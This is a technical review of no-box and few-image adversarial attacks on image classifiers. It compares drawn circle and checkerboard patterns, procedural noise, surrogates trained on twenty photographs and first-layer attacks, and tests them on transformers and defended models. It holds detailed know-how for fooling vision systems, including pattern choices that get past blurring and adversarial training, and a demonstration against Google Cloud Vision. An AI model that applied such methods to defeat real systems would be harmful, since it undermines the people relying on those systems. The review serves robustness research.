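Fine detail taken from an ordinary photograph is a poor substitute for the drawing. The average success rate was 25.66% with detail from a photograph of a robin and 39.01% with detail from one of a flower head, the best of the four photographs.

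Misclassified images often receive the same wrong label. At 16/255, "shower curtain" accounted for 75.75% of ResNet-152's mistakes and 47.69% of MobileNet v2's. Zhang and colleagues observe that real photographs of shower curtains contain similar repeating circles in their fine detail.

In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), Zhang, Benz and colleagues had studied this behaviour in *universal perturbations*, single fixed changes that each fool a classifier on most images. A universal perturbation computed from VGG-16's weights changed 97.4% of the model's predictions, and the model classified 90.1% of all the images as "brain coral". Given the perturbation alone, without a photograph, the model produced almost the same distribution of class scores as it did on average for the attacked photographs, so it was mostly responding to the perturbation.

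The circles may work this way on ResNet-152. On SENet, the most common wrong label accounted for only 13.64% of mistakes, so the pattern seems to disrupt recognition there without consistently suggesting another object.

### Circles against auto-encoders

At a budget of 0.1, Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.13%, compared with 68.74% for the best attack of Li and colleagues. The higher average includes two small networks that Li and colleagues did not test, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet, which the circles fooled on more than 99% of images. The extra victims barely raise the average, since the circles average 97.77% on the eight architectures that both papers name.

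The image sets also differ. Li and colleagues used 5,000 photographs from half of the ImageNet categories, whereas the circles were tested on 10,000 from all of them. All ten models had classified those 10,000 correctly, so they are probably harder than average to attack. Correcting the lower figure for mistakes the victim models made before the attack widens the gap.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues had tested drawn patterns a year earlier, and their results allow a closer comparison. They reported victim accuracy on the same eight architectures and at the same budget of 0.1 as Li and colleagues, though not necessarily on the same photographs. They tried each pattern on the original image and on versions from which they had first removed fine detail, using either a Fourier filter or singular value decomposition, which approximates an image with fewer components.

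| Perturbation, budget 0.1 | Original detail kept | Detail removed, Fourier filter | Detail removed, singular value decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.3% | 48.1% | 51.2% |
| Horizontal stripes | 35.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Vertical stripes | 32.3% | 28.4% | 26.7% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

The best auto-encoder reduced victim accuracy to 31.26%. A plain checkerboard was stronger on average but did worse on Inception v3, SENet and the wide ResNet. With the Fourier filter, the checkerboard beat the auto-encoder on all eight victims, although by less than one percentage point on the wide ResNet. Even vertical stripes did better than the auto-encoder on average once the attacker had removed the fine detail.

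The noise results count more heavily against the weaker surrogates. Uniform noise left victim accuracy at 67.3%, while an attack on an ordinary classifier trained on twenty images left it at 81.29%, so using that classifier was apparently less effective than adding noise. With the Fourier filter, noise brought accuracy to 48.1%, lower than the plain auto-encoder's 57.78% and within three points of the rotation and jigsaw surrogates. Li and colleagues had no noise baseline, so their results could not show this.

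Malik and colleagues' improved training narrows the gap. Their best published setting left seven of these victims at 22.30%, compared with 20.99% for the filtered checkerboard. That difference is too small to show which attack is stronger, especially since the tests may have used different photographs. The circles are still much stronger than both.

The size of the drawn patterns' lead over the best original auto-encoder is less certain. It is about ten points for the checkerboard and 29 for the circles, but neither paper tests both patterns on the same images. The later paper does not make this comparison even though the two papers appear to share an author, Chaoning Zhang. It cites the earlier paper among attacks that need training and describes Li and colleagues' work as the only previous attempt at a no-box attack.

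### Smaller budgets and other tasks

The circles are less effective at 16/255, with a success rate of 88.67% on the ten ImageNet classifiers. On the eight shared architectures the rate is 86.38%, almost the same as the 86.72% that a fully trained ResNet-50 surrogate achieved with I-FGSM and ILA in the 2022 experiments. The image sets were different, but at this budget the circles appear to be about as effective as a reasonably strong transfer attack whose surrogate was trained on 1.2 million photographs.

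Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison on their own images. PI-MI-DI²-FGSM, the strongest transfer attack they tried, averaged 88.84% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and the circles averaged 88.79% on the same nine victims. The two attacks differed much more on individual victims. On the wide ResNet, which has a similar architecture to the surrogate, the transfer attack reached 97.80% and the circles 79.26%. On Inception v3, the transfer attack reached 77.90% and the circles 90.37%. The best attacks in the 2026 benchmark do better still.

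Success is much lower on *fine-grained* tasks, where a classifier must distinguish similar things such as bird species. Zhang and colleagues attacked nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft at a budget of 10/255. The circles' success rate averaged 38.85%, ranging from 24.53% on one bird classifier to 64.95% on one car classifier.

The strongest attack competing with the circles was BIA, which trains a network to generate perturbations using ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and a pre-trained classifier. It averaged 48.05% when that classifier was ResNet-152 and 35.50% when it was VGG-19. The circles did better than one version and worse than the other, so BIA leads only when the attacker has a suitable pre-trained model. The budget, the image size and the task all changed between the ImageNet and fine-grained tests, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall from 88.67%.

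Drawn patterns also affect models other than image classifiers. Zhang, Benz and colleagues used them to roughly halve the average precision of two object detectors, from 37.0% to 18.3% and from 37.9% to 18.0%. For DeepLabV3, which assigns a category to every pixel, the overlap between predicted and correct regions fell from 67.4% to 20.3%.

The evidence from a commercial system is more limited. Zhang and colleagues applied the circles at 16/255 to a few images and submitted them to Google Cloud Vision. For a photograph of a fish, the first five labels changed from "Fish", "Fin", "Seafood", "Ray-finned fish" and "Marine biology" to "Reptile", "Turtle", "Terrestrial animal", "Pattern" and "Art". The service had apparently detected the drawing. These demonstrations have no success rate, so they can't be compared with Li and colleagues' Clarifai results.

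### Noise, textures and single waves

Besides circles and checkerboards, an attacker without a surrogate can use procedural noise. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried two types that film and game studios use to generate natural-looking textures. *Perlin noise* places random gradients at the points of a grid and interpolates smoothly between them, and a sine function then turns the result into winding bands. *Gabor noise* adds up many randomly placed copies of a small striped blob. Each type has only four adjustable parameters.

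They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind at random and added every pattern to 5,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255. Inception v3 mislabelled 22.3% of these photographs before the attack. Its error rates afterwards varied widely from pattern to pattern:

| Perturbation | Weakest pattern | Median pattern | Strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor noise | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
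| Perlin noise | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

The median is the fair figure for a no-box attacker, who has to pick a pattern without knowing how well it works. After correction for the photographs Inception v3 already misclassified, the median Perlin pattern fooled it on at least 45.6% of the rest. Co and colleagues also report a much higher figure of 98.3%, but that is for VGG-19 and counts an image as fooled if any of 1,000 patterns works on it. An attacker would have to query the classifier to find a pattern that works on a given image.

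Patterns that worked well against one classifier usually worked well against the others, with correlations of at least 0.80. One Perlin pattern produced error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 73.2% on Inception v3. An attacker could therefore choose a pattern by testing it on any public classifier, although the attack would then not be strictly no-box.

Co and colleagues also varied the number of directions in which the stripes of Gabor noise run, but this number correlated only weakly with success (0.16 at most). This counts against one natural explanation for why circles work better than squares, which is that circles contain edges in every direction.

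Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, offer a mathematical reason why regular patterns are so effective. Because a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, a regular wave comes out as a wave of the same frequency, with only its height and position changed. For a filter g and a wave of frequency ω, in one dimension,

g ∗ e^(iωn) = ĝ(ω) · e^(iωn)

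where n is the position and ĝ(ω) is the factor by which the filter scales that wave. A stack of layers multiplies these factors. If every layer scaled one wave by 1.5 and another by 0.9 (invented figures), ten layers would enlarge the first about 58 times and shrink the second to about a third.

Tsuzuku and Sato prove that, for a stack of convolutional layers with several colour channels, single waves are among the input changes that affect the output most. The proof assumes that the network has no nonlinear steps and that images wrap around at their edges. Neither is true of real classifiers, so the proof suggests single waves as perturbations to try but doesn't show that they will work.

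Their experiments support the suggestion. Convolutional networks were sensitive to certain frequencies in most of the tests, while networks without convolutions mostly were not. On ImageNet, adding one wave to every photograph changed between 34.6% and 49.7% of the predictions of four classifiers at 10/255, and between 62.3% and 76.3% at 20/255. Random noise changed at most 11.5% at 10/255 and 19.7% at 20/255.

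This is not quite a no-box result, because Tsuzuku and Sato chose the frequency by measuring which one fooled these same four classifiers most often on average. But they used one frequency for all four, so the attacker would not have to tune it for each victim.

The most harmful waves on ImageNet had middle frequencies. This need not contradict Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on high frequencies, because "fine detail" in HIT means whatever a 17-pixel blur removes, which includes much of the middle range.

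Mou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *No-Box Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Image Classifiers via Artificial Textures*, use artificial textures as universal perturbations and report the highest success rate at a small budget, 80% at 10/255. They present universal no-box perturbations as unexplored, although the checkerboard and the procedural noise are earlier examples. They also found that transfer attacks succeed more often when started from one of their artificial textures, which suggests that combining a texture with a surrogate can be useful.

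### What twenty photographs might add

For untargeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, published results give an attacker little reason to collect twenty photographs and train a surrogate on them. The best of the drawn patterns is a stronger attack, needs no training and works immediately on any image.

Small budgets don't obviously favour the auto-encoder either. Interpolating between Li and colleagues' results at 0.03 and 0.08 suggests that, at 10/255, their attack would make the victim models misclassify roughly a fifth of the images they had classified correctly. A single wave changed about 40% of predictions at that budget. This comparison is only rough, because the two measures differ and the wave's frequency was tuned on the victims.

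The results are closer on faces. In Hurtik and Sochor's tests, an attack without training did almost as well as a prototypical auto-encoder trained on thousands of photographs. An auto-encoder might still have an advantage because it tailors the perturbation to each image. A defender who has seen one tiled drawing could look for the same drawing in other images.

The auto-encoders may also be partly reproducing a drawn pattern. Li and colleagues describe moiré-like artefacts in their attacked images, and moiré is a fine, repeating texture. If the perturbation works mainly because of that texture, the twenty photographs may contribute little beyond it.

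An experiment could separate these possibilities with four comparisons:

| Comparison | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| Trained auto-encoder against the same network with random weights | Whether training matters, or only the network's design |
| Auto-encoder trained on twenty photographs against one trained on twenty drawings | Whether the training images have to be photographs |
| Perturbation on its own image against the same perturbation moved to another image | Whether the attack is tailored to the image |
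| Circles refined on a trained auto-encoder against circles refined on an untrained one | Whether the photographs add anything to a drawing |

The first comparison is the most basic because a convolutional network with random weights still applies the same filters across the whole image, so it could favour regular patterns without any training. The last comparison is the most relevant to an attacker, who can combine the two methods.

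The researchers would have to test all the attacks on the same photographs, limited to those that every victim classifies correctly. Removing fine detail should be an option for both methods, since it lowered victim accuracy by 4.5 points for the checkerboard and 19.2 for noise, and Li and colleagues never tried it. The researchers would also have to choose the pattern's tiling and density using classifiers outside the test. The experiment should include budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 as well as 0.1, because at 0.1 the circles already fool most victims on more than 98% of images, which leaves almost no room for a surrogate to improve on them.

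## Why can so few images suffice?

Twenty photographs are too few to train a network to recognize a goldfish. The surrogates that Li and colleagues trained on them, including auto-encoders, did only moderately better than chance on new photographs. Yet perturbations made using the auto-encoders fooled large classifiers. Whatever helps the attack must therefore be simpler than the appearance of a class.

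Three explanations fit at least part of the evidence. The early layers of image classifiers detect edges and textures that occur in nearly all photographs, so a few images may be enough to train those layers. An attacker may also need to imitate only the early layers, so mistakes deeper in the surrogate would barely weaken the attack. Or the surrogate may hardly matter, because changing pixel values by up to 0.1 damages an image enough to confuse any classifier.

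### Edges and textures from one picture

A filter in an early layer covers only a small patch of the image. In AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, the first filters are 11 by 11 pixels, and a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 60,516 overlapping patches of that size. Twenty photographs contain about 1.2 million. Neighbouring patches are nearly identical, so they provide much less information than the same number of separate examples would, but they still include many more examples of edges than of whole objects such as fish.

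Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, trained AlexNet without labels on a single picture. They expanded it to 1,281,167 training images, as many as ImageNet's training set contains, by cropping, rescaling, rotating, flipping and recolouring it. The smallest crops covered a thousandth of the picture. One of their three methods, DeepCluster, repeatedly groups images with similar features and trains the network to predict each image's group.

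To measure what each layer had learned, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on that layer's output, using the labelled ImageNet photographs. A higher accuracy means that the layer extracts more information relevant to the classes. The table gives these accuracies for four of the networks:

| Training of AlexNet | Source images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
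|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0 | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 1 | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| DeepCluster, ImageNet | 1.28 million | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary training with labels | 1.28 million | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

Training on one photograph gave a slightly higher score than training on 1.28 million labelled ones in the first layer, but a score 29.5 percentage points lower in the fifth. Additional photographs did not improve the first layer, which scored 18.5% with ten and 19.5% with 1,000. The choice of picture also mattered little for this layer. A small drawing (600 by 225 pixels) reached 19.7%, and a photograph with large areas of sky and sea reached 18.9%.

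One photograph did not fully replace the dataset, even for the early layers. In another test, Asano and colleagues froze the first two layers and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. The classifier was 42.6% accurate when the frozen layers were random, 52.5% when they had been trained on one photograph, and 59.4% after ordinary training. By this measure, training the early layers on one photograph closed about 60% of the gap.

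The result also depended heavily on the altered copies. In smaller tests on CIFAR-10, the first layer of a network trained on one unaltered picture scored 57.9%, barely above the 57.8% for random weights. Random rescaling alone raised the score to 67.9%.

That makes this explanation hard to apply to the auto-encoders, because the rotation and jigsaw tasks produce far fewer versions of each photograph, with none of this rescaling. Auto-encoders may need fewer altered copies because they output a value for every pixel, so each patch contributes its own error to the training loss. But this is only a plausible guess, because Li and colleagues didn't measure what each layer of their encoder had learned.

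The explanation fits Malik and colleagues' success with surrogates trained on paintings, which have edges and textures but not the victims' categories. It doesn't explain why imitating the early layers would be enough to fool a victim whose later layers are far better than the surrogate's.

### Attacking the first layer

Sun and colleagues took up that question, citing Asano and colleagues' result. They trained an ordinary classifier, which Li and colleagues had found almost useless as a surrogate, on 1,000 photographs, one for each ImageNet category. The classifier, a reduced ResNet-18, labelled 96.38% of its training images correctly but only 2.36% of test images. The same kind of surrogate trained on the full dataset reached 63.24%.

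They ignored the classifier's output and attacked its first layer. The attacker picks a *guide*, a photograph from another category, and alters the original image until the two produce similar features:

minimise d( φ(x′), φ(g) ), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here φ is the output of the chosen layer, g is the guide and d is a measure of distance between features.

The surrogate's first layer still differs from the victim's, and Sun and colleagues try to compensate for the difference with a method they call Error TransFormer (ETF). Let W be the surrogate's first-layer weights, and suppose that the victim's weights are W + WA for some unknown matrix A. Then

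(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax)

The victim's first layer therefore responds to the image x exactly as the surrogate's would respond to a slightly different image, x + Ax. For example, suppose a surrogate filter has weights 2 and −1, and the victim's are 10% larger, at 2.2 and −1.1. For pixel values of 0.5 and 0.3, the surrogate's response is 0.70 and the victim's is 0.77. The surrogate would also give 0.77 if the pixel values were 10% larger, at 0.55 and 0.33.

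The attacker does not know A and can't calculate this shift, so ETF assumes the worst shift of a limited size, τ:

minimise over x′ the maximum over Δ₁ and Δ₂ of d( φ(x′ + Δ₁), φ(g + Δ₂) ), with ‖Δ₁‖ ≤ τ and ‖Δ₂‖ ≤ τ

The inner step searches for small shifts that push the features of the two images apart. The outer step changes x′, within the pixel budget, to bring the features together despite those shifts. A perturbation that works under the worst shifts should depend less on the surrogate's exact weights.

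The derivation is less rigorous than it looks. A first layer usually outputs more numbers than it receives, so an exact A may not exist for the whole image, although Sun and colleagues assume one does. ETF also chooses the shifts to the two images independently, whereas a single error in the weights would shift both in related ways. ETF is better understood as a way of making the attack less sensitive to details, and better judged by its results.

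These are the average accuracies of the seven victims, using PGD to make the perturbations:

| Surrogate and point of attack | Training images | Victim accuracy, budget 0.1 | Victim accuracy, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 66.99% | 66.99% |
| Small-data classifier, final output | 1,000 | 50.31% | 58.80% |
| Small-data classifier, first layer | 1,000 | 26.69% | 47.58% |
| Small-data classifier, first layer with ETF | 1,000 | 17.37% | 42.61% |
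| Full-data classifier, final output | 1.2 million | 14.25% | 23.69% |

At a budget of 0.1, attacking the surrogate's first layer instead of its last lowered victim accuracy by a further 23.62 points, with no change to the surrogate's training. This is the best evidence that a surrogate's early layers can be useful even when its later ones are not. Attacking later blocks brought no improvement.

ETF lowered accuracy by another 9.32 points, but the assumed shifts may not account for all of that. Sun and colleagues also changed how they measured distance, from the L2 norm in the plain first-layer attack to a contrastive loss in ETF. A version that looked for the worst error in the weights was much weaker than ETF, leaving accuracy at 29.81%. Sun and colleagues explain that an attacker has a guide for how the features should change but not for the weights.

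Further tests suggest that the attack depends on general low-level features. Without heavy augmentation of the 1,000 training images, victim accuracy under ETF was 35.50%, about twice as high as with it. Labels made almost no difference, since a surrogate trained without them reduced accuracy to 18.08%. A ResNet-50 trained on a separate dataset, STL-10, reduced accuracy slightly more than the original surrogate did, to 15.96%, though it was also a larger network.

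The number of images still matters. Sun and colleagues report that a surrogate trained on ten photographs per category, or 10,000 in all, made the attack as strong as one trained on 1.2 million. They also report that the attack still works with only two or ten photographs in total. They show these results only in a plot, so it is hard to say precisely how much weaker the attack gets when the number of images drops from 1,000 to ten.

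One of Li and colleagues' results seems to conflict with this explanation. TAP, which perturbs all layers of a surrogate, worked poorly on an ordinary classifier trained on twenty images. If the early layers had been good enough, TAP should have done better. Perhaps the later layers dominated TAP's objective, or Li and colleagues' augmentation was too weak for the early layers to learn much. Attacking only the first layer of the same classifier would help show whether its early layers were good enough.

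Sun and colleagues also don't compare attacks on the first layers of the two surrogates, because they attack the full-data classifier only at its output. If those layers are nearly interchangeable, the two attacks should give about the same result.

### Surrogates that classify badly

A surrogate with 2.36% accuracy is hard to reconcile with a common account of transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that classifiers rely on features that predict the class well but can be altered by small changes to the image. Classifiers trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to learn similar features, so an attack that exploits these features in one model also works on others. On this account, a surrogate that has learned almost no predictive features should give an attacker little to exploit.

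The account may well be right for fully trained surrogates attacked at their output. Sun and colleagues' attack on the output of their small-data classifier was weak. The first-layer attack, by contrast, only has to change the low-level features that the victim's later layers depend on, so the surrogate need not have learned which features indicate which class.

A more accurate surrogate doesn't always produce perturbations that transfer better, even when the attacker has the full training set. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 90 passes through the data and saved a copy after each pass. They used the copies to generate perturbations with a budget of 0.05, then tested these on separately trained victims. Perturbations from a ResNet18 transferred best when training was roughly a quarter to a half complete.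 With MI-FGSM, the best intermediate copy reduced the accuracy of another ResNet18 to 2.23%, compared with 15.63% for the fully trained copy. When the victim was a GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, the figures were 5.62% and 26.64%.

Stopping early helped more than adding ILA. With the fully trained surrogate, ILA lowered the first victim's accuracy from 15.63% to 10.39%, but the undertrained surrogate lowered it to 2.23% without ILA. An attacker could also choose when to stop without querying the victim, because for every attack except TAP, the same copy of the surrogate worked best against all the victims.

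The gains on ImageNet were smaller and less consistent. An undertrained DenseNet121 reduced a ResNet18 victim's accuracy to 5.31%, compared with 17.08% for the fully trained version, but undertraining made almost no difference when MobileNetV2 was the surrogate.

Miller and Vosoughi give two reasons for the effect. Undertrained surrogates have gradients that more closely resemble those of other models. Their loss surfaces are also less curved, so an attack is less likely to get stuck at a peak that exists only in the surrogate. A statistical model based on gradient similarity, curvature and the choice of surrogate accounted for 68% of the variation in victim accuracy. MobileNetV2 fits this explanation, since its curvature did not dip partway through training.

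However, an undertrained network differs from one trained on a few images. Miller and Vosoughi's surrogates were trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for several passes but did not yet fit them closely, while Li and colleagues' ordinary classifiers were trained on only twenty images and fitted them almost perfectly. The finding therefore supports the idea that close fitting can harm transfer, which would help explain why the auto-encoders did better, but it doesn't show that a surrogate can do without data.

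### Damage to the image

The size of the perturbation budget can't be the whole explanation. Within the same limit of 0.1, perturbations from Li and colleagues' ordinary classifiers lowered victim accuracy by only about six points, so the choice of surrogate matters too. Sun and colleagues' three attacks on their small-data classifier also shared a budget, but their results ranged from 50.31% to 17.37%.

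These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because a budget limits the largest change to any pixel but not the average change. A weak attack might therefore leave many pixels nearly untouched, although the prototypical auto-encoder also kept its advantage when the attacks had the same L2 limit.

Even so, the moiré-like artefacts suggest considerable damage. Li and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a classifier's decision. After the attack, VGG-19 responded less to animals' distinctive body parts and more to irrelevant background.

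The perturbations in these attention maps might divert the classifier from the animal because they exploit the surrogate's features, or simply because their texture is strong enough to obscure the animal. The maps cover a few examples and a single victim model, and Li and colleagues show none for noise or a drawn pattern at the same budget. If maps for those perturbations differed from the existing ones, that would be better evidence that the auto-encoder adds something specific.

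The effect of the budget also points towards damage. When Sun and colleagues halved the budget from 0.1 to 0.05, the minimum share of initially correct images that the victims misclassified under ETF fell from 74.1% to 36.4%. For the full-data surrogate, it fell only from 78.7% to 64.6%. The gap in victim accuracy between the two attacks grew from about three points to almost 19. The claim in Sun and colleagues' abstract that an attack using one image per category performs only about 3% worse is based on the gap at 0.1.

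Damage and shallow layers are not really competing explanations, however, because these attacks damage the image in a way that early layers are especially sensitive to. The drawn patterns fooled the victims much more often than scattered noise with the same limit, so the arrangement of the changes matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues observed that early layers respond mostly to edges and texture. A fine, regular texture therefore changes those layers' output across the whole image, whether it comes from a drawing or from a surrogate that has learned little more than edges.

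This would also explain why few-image attacks need large perturbation budgets. An attacker who can only disrupt low-level features has to add texture strong enough to compete with the photograph's own. A surrogate trained on the full data also has later layers similar to the victim's, so the attacker can look for small changes that those layers amplify. No experiment has tested this explanation directly on the auto-encoders, but it fits the results at both budgets better than size alone does.

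The drawn patterns partly serve as a structured-noise control, but neither Li and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report attacking an untrained surrogate with random weights. Asano and colleagues' measurements give some reason to expect that such an attack would have an effect. Their random first layer scored 11.6%, more than half the 19.3% of the fully trained one, so random filters extract some useful information.

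The closest evidence from adversarial attacks suggests that at least a little training matters. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) started two networks from different random weights and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after each training step. The perturbations began to align after the first few steps, when the networks had typically used a small fraction of the training data and neither had become more accurate. Networks can therefore develop a shared weakness early in training, but the angle between two barely trained networks does not measure how often either one's perturbations would fool a fully trained victim.

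## Do these attacks work on transformers, defended models and current systems?

If few-image attacks mainly disrupt edges and texture, they may be less effective on a classifier that processes images differently or one trained to withstand such changes. The eight victim models in Li and colleagues' ImageNet test were all ordinary convolutional networks with designs published by 2019. There is less evidence on transformers and defended models, and almost none on the large models now in use.

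### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from all the others. A convolutional network combines only neighbouring pixels in its early layers.

Malik and colleagues used surrogates trained on twenty images to attack four transformers: the "tiny" ViT-T and DeiT-T and the "small" ViT-S and DeiT-S. The DeiT models have essentially the same design as the ViT models but were trained differently. The table gives victim accuracy on the same 5,000 photographs as before. "Old" is Li and colleagues' training, and "new" is adversarial pixel restoration, which trains the auto-encoder on slightly perturbed images.

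| Surrogate | ViT-T, 0.1 | DeiT-T, 0.1 | ViT-S, 0.1 | DeiT-S, 0.1 | Average, 0.1 | Average, 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, old | 36.62% | 45.30% | 62.10% | 62.42% | 51.61% | 58.61% |
| Jigsaw, new | 18.00% | 43.50% | 52.48% | 59.50% | 43.37% | 54.09% |
| Rotation, old | 37.80% | 46.10% | 60.38% | 62.00% | 51.57% | 59.06% |
| Rotation, new | 19.64% | 40.84% | 48.62% | 55.22% | 41.08% | 52.54% |
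| Prototypical, old | 21.50% | 38.18% | 50.28% | 54.96% | 41.23% | 51.17% |
| Prototypical, new | 16.74% | 34.16% | 45.30% | 51.54% | 36.94% | 48.86% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the old prototypical attack reduced average accuracy to 41.23% for the transformers and 29.29% for the seven convolutional victims. The new one reduced it to 36.94% for the transformers and 22.84% for the convolutional models. Malik and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust to these attacks.

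That is true on average, but the four transformers differ widely. Under the new prototypical attack, ViT-T was less accurate than every convolutional victim except MobileNet v2, while DeiT-S was 16.50 points more accurate than SENet, the hardest convolutional victim to fool. Malik and colleagues do not give the transformers' accuracy before the attack. Smaller models usually start lower, so part of the 34.80-point difference between ViT-T and DeiT-S may not come from the attack. Training probably matters too, since ViT-T and DeiT-T share a design but differed by 17.42 points.

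The new training also helped less against transformers. With the jigsaw surrogate, it lowered transformer accuracy by 8.24 points, compared with 18.90 for convolutional victims, and much of the drop for transformers came from ViT-T alone. On DeiT-T, the new jigsaw attack was 1.80 points stronger than the old one at 0.1 but 2.16 points weaker at 0.08.

The transformer results weaken the case for doing without labels. Malik and colleagues report that their label-free attacks outperform the older prototypical attack on both kinds of victim. But on the transformers, only the rotation version does so at a perturbation limit of 0.1, by 0.15 points, and neither version does at 0.08.

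Training the surrogate on more images strengthened the attack, as it had against convolutional victims. At 0.08, the rotation surrogate trained on 79,000 paintings reduced the transformers' accuracy to 42.04%, lower than any surrogate trained on twenty photographs did.

Malik and colleagues did not attack the transformers using a fully trained surrogate, so it is unclear whether few-image attacks weaken more on transformers than ordinary transfer attacks do. The evidence on drawn patterns is even weaker, because none of the ten ordinary ImageNet classifiers that Zhang and colleagues attacked with circles is a transformer. Tsuzuku and Sato's explanation of why regular waves are so effective relies on convolution, so it may not apply to transformers either.

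### Adversarially trained victims

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, makes a victim harder to fool, though often less accurate on ordinary images. But Li and colleagues report that it did not make a model secure against their attack. An adversarially trained ResNet labelled only 39.24% of their attacked images correctly, compared with 54.12% when the surrogate was an ordinary classifier trained on the same few images. They don't give the perturbation budget or the model's accuracy before the attack, so it is unclear how much the attack lowered its accuracy.

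The 54.12% figure allows a rough estimate of the ResNet's original accuracy. The same weak attack lowered undefended victims' accuracy by only about six points at 0.1. If it did as little harm here, the ResNet probably started at about 55 to 60%, and Li and colleagues' stronger attack lowered its accuracy by 15 to 20 points, compared with 54 points for the undefended ResNet-152 at 0.1. On this reading, adversarial training prevented much of the damage, and the final accuracy was low largely because the original accuracy was low.

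Malik and colleagues tested several robust versions of ResNet-50 and also found them less vulnerable. The most resistant models had been trained against larger perturbations with a limit on each pixel's change, and were less accurate on unaltered images. The results appear only in a plot.

Zhang and colleagues give more detail for the circles, which they tested on six defended models at 16/255. Three of the models had undergone *ensemble adversarial training*, in which developers use perturbations made on other, fixed models. The other three came from work on *feature denoising*, which combines adversarial training against the model itself with filters that remove noise between layers. For comparison, the researchers ran transfer attacks from four fully trained classifiers at once. These are the average error rates, calculated from the results for each model:

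| Attack at 16/255 | Ensemble adversarial training | Feature-denoising group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21% | 11.58% |
| TI-FGSM | 20.55% | 13.67% |
| PI-FGSM | 30.05% | 14.02% |
| PI-TI-DI²-FGSM | 65.28% | 15.13% |
| Circles | 56.90% | 16.92% |

(TI-FGSM smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, and PI-TI-DI²-FGSM combines this with two of the refinements described earlier.)

The circles fooled ordinary classifiers on 88.67% of images and the ensemble-trained models on 47.72 to 61.86%, which is still a serious failure for a defence. The feature-denoising models had error rates of 13.64 to 20.68% under attack, but they already mislabelled 8.72 to 14.52% of the images without an attack, so the circles added only about five or six percentage points.

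Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 36.91% across all six models and conclude that current defences "have not achieved real security". That conclusion fits the ensemble-trained models, but the feature-denoising group withstood almost everything in the test, including attacks transferred from four fully trained models. Most of this protection apparently came from adversarial training rather than the denoising filters. The circles raised the error of the group's baseline ResNet-152, which has no filters, by 6.16 points, compared with 4.95 for the version with filters.

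Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the pattern for each group. They usually used a 6 × 6 tiling, but larger circles in a 2 × 2 tiling worked best on the ensemble-trained models, and a single untiled pattern worked best on the feature-denoising group. They suggest that defences can filter out thin lines more easily. The choice of pattern can matter a great deal, since rhombuses in a 7 × 7 tiling fooled the ensemble-trained models on only 6.61% of images.

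A strict no-box attacker would not know which defence, if any, the victim has, so the 2 × 2 tiling is a reasonable compromise. Its success rate on ordinary classifiers was still 80.44%, about eight points below the best.

Both papers suggest that developers could train classifiers on the images these attacks produce. Drawn patterns would be especially easy to use this way because a developer can generate them without training a surrogate, but neither paper reports trying it.

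### Cleaning the image first

Some defences process the image before it reaches an unmodified classifier. Malik and colleagues tested one called NRP, a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. Their surrogates remained more effective than Li and colleagues' against both convolutional networks and transformers protected by NRP. They report the results in plots and mainly compare the two attacks, so this is weak evidence about how much protection NRP gives.

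Zhang and colleagues found that two simpler kinds of processing, JPEG compression at quality 75 and a 5-by-5-pixel blur, were not effective defences against the circles. They explain that the attack uses a much wider, 17-pixel blur to extract detail from the pattern, which leaves much of the perturbation too coarse for light processing to remove.

A 17-pixel blur suppressed the 6 × 6 tiling but made the attack with a single large set of circles more successful, because it removed details the classifier needed while leaving the coarse pattern largely intact. Attackers therefore have a reason to use larger circles when a defender blurs every image.

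### Transfer attacks on recent defences

Most of these defended models are old, and the budgets are large. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used a stricter test, with a budget of 4/255 and nine defended ImageNet models from the RobustBench ranking. It did not test few-image surrogates or drawn patterns, but its results show how well attackers with fully trained surrogates do. It counts an attack as successful if the attack changes the model's prediction, so the model's existing mistakes do not inflate the results.

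LGV, the strongest of the pure transfer attacks, succeeded on 90.11% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 2.92% against an adversarially trained one. Even at 16/255, no pure transfer attack exceeded 20% against the defended model.

Access made a large difference on defended models, as the success rates at 4/255 show:

| What the attacker has | Attack | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
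|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, undefended surrogate | Best of ten transfer attacks | 2.92% | 1.14% |
| Victim's scores in response to queries | Square Attack | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| Victim's weights | AutoAttack | 43.84% | 25.98% |

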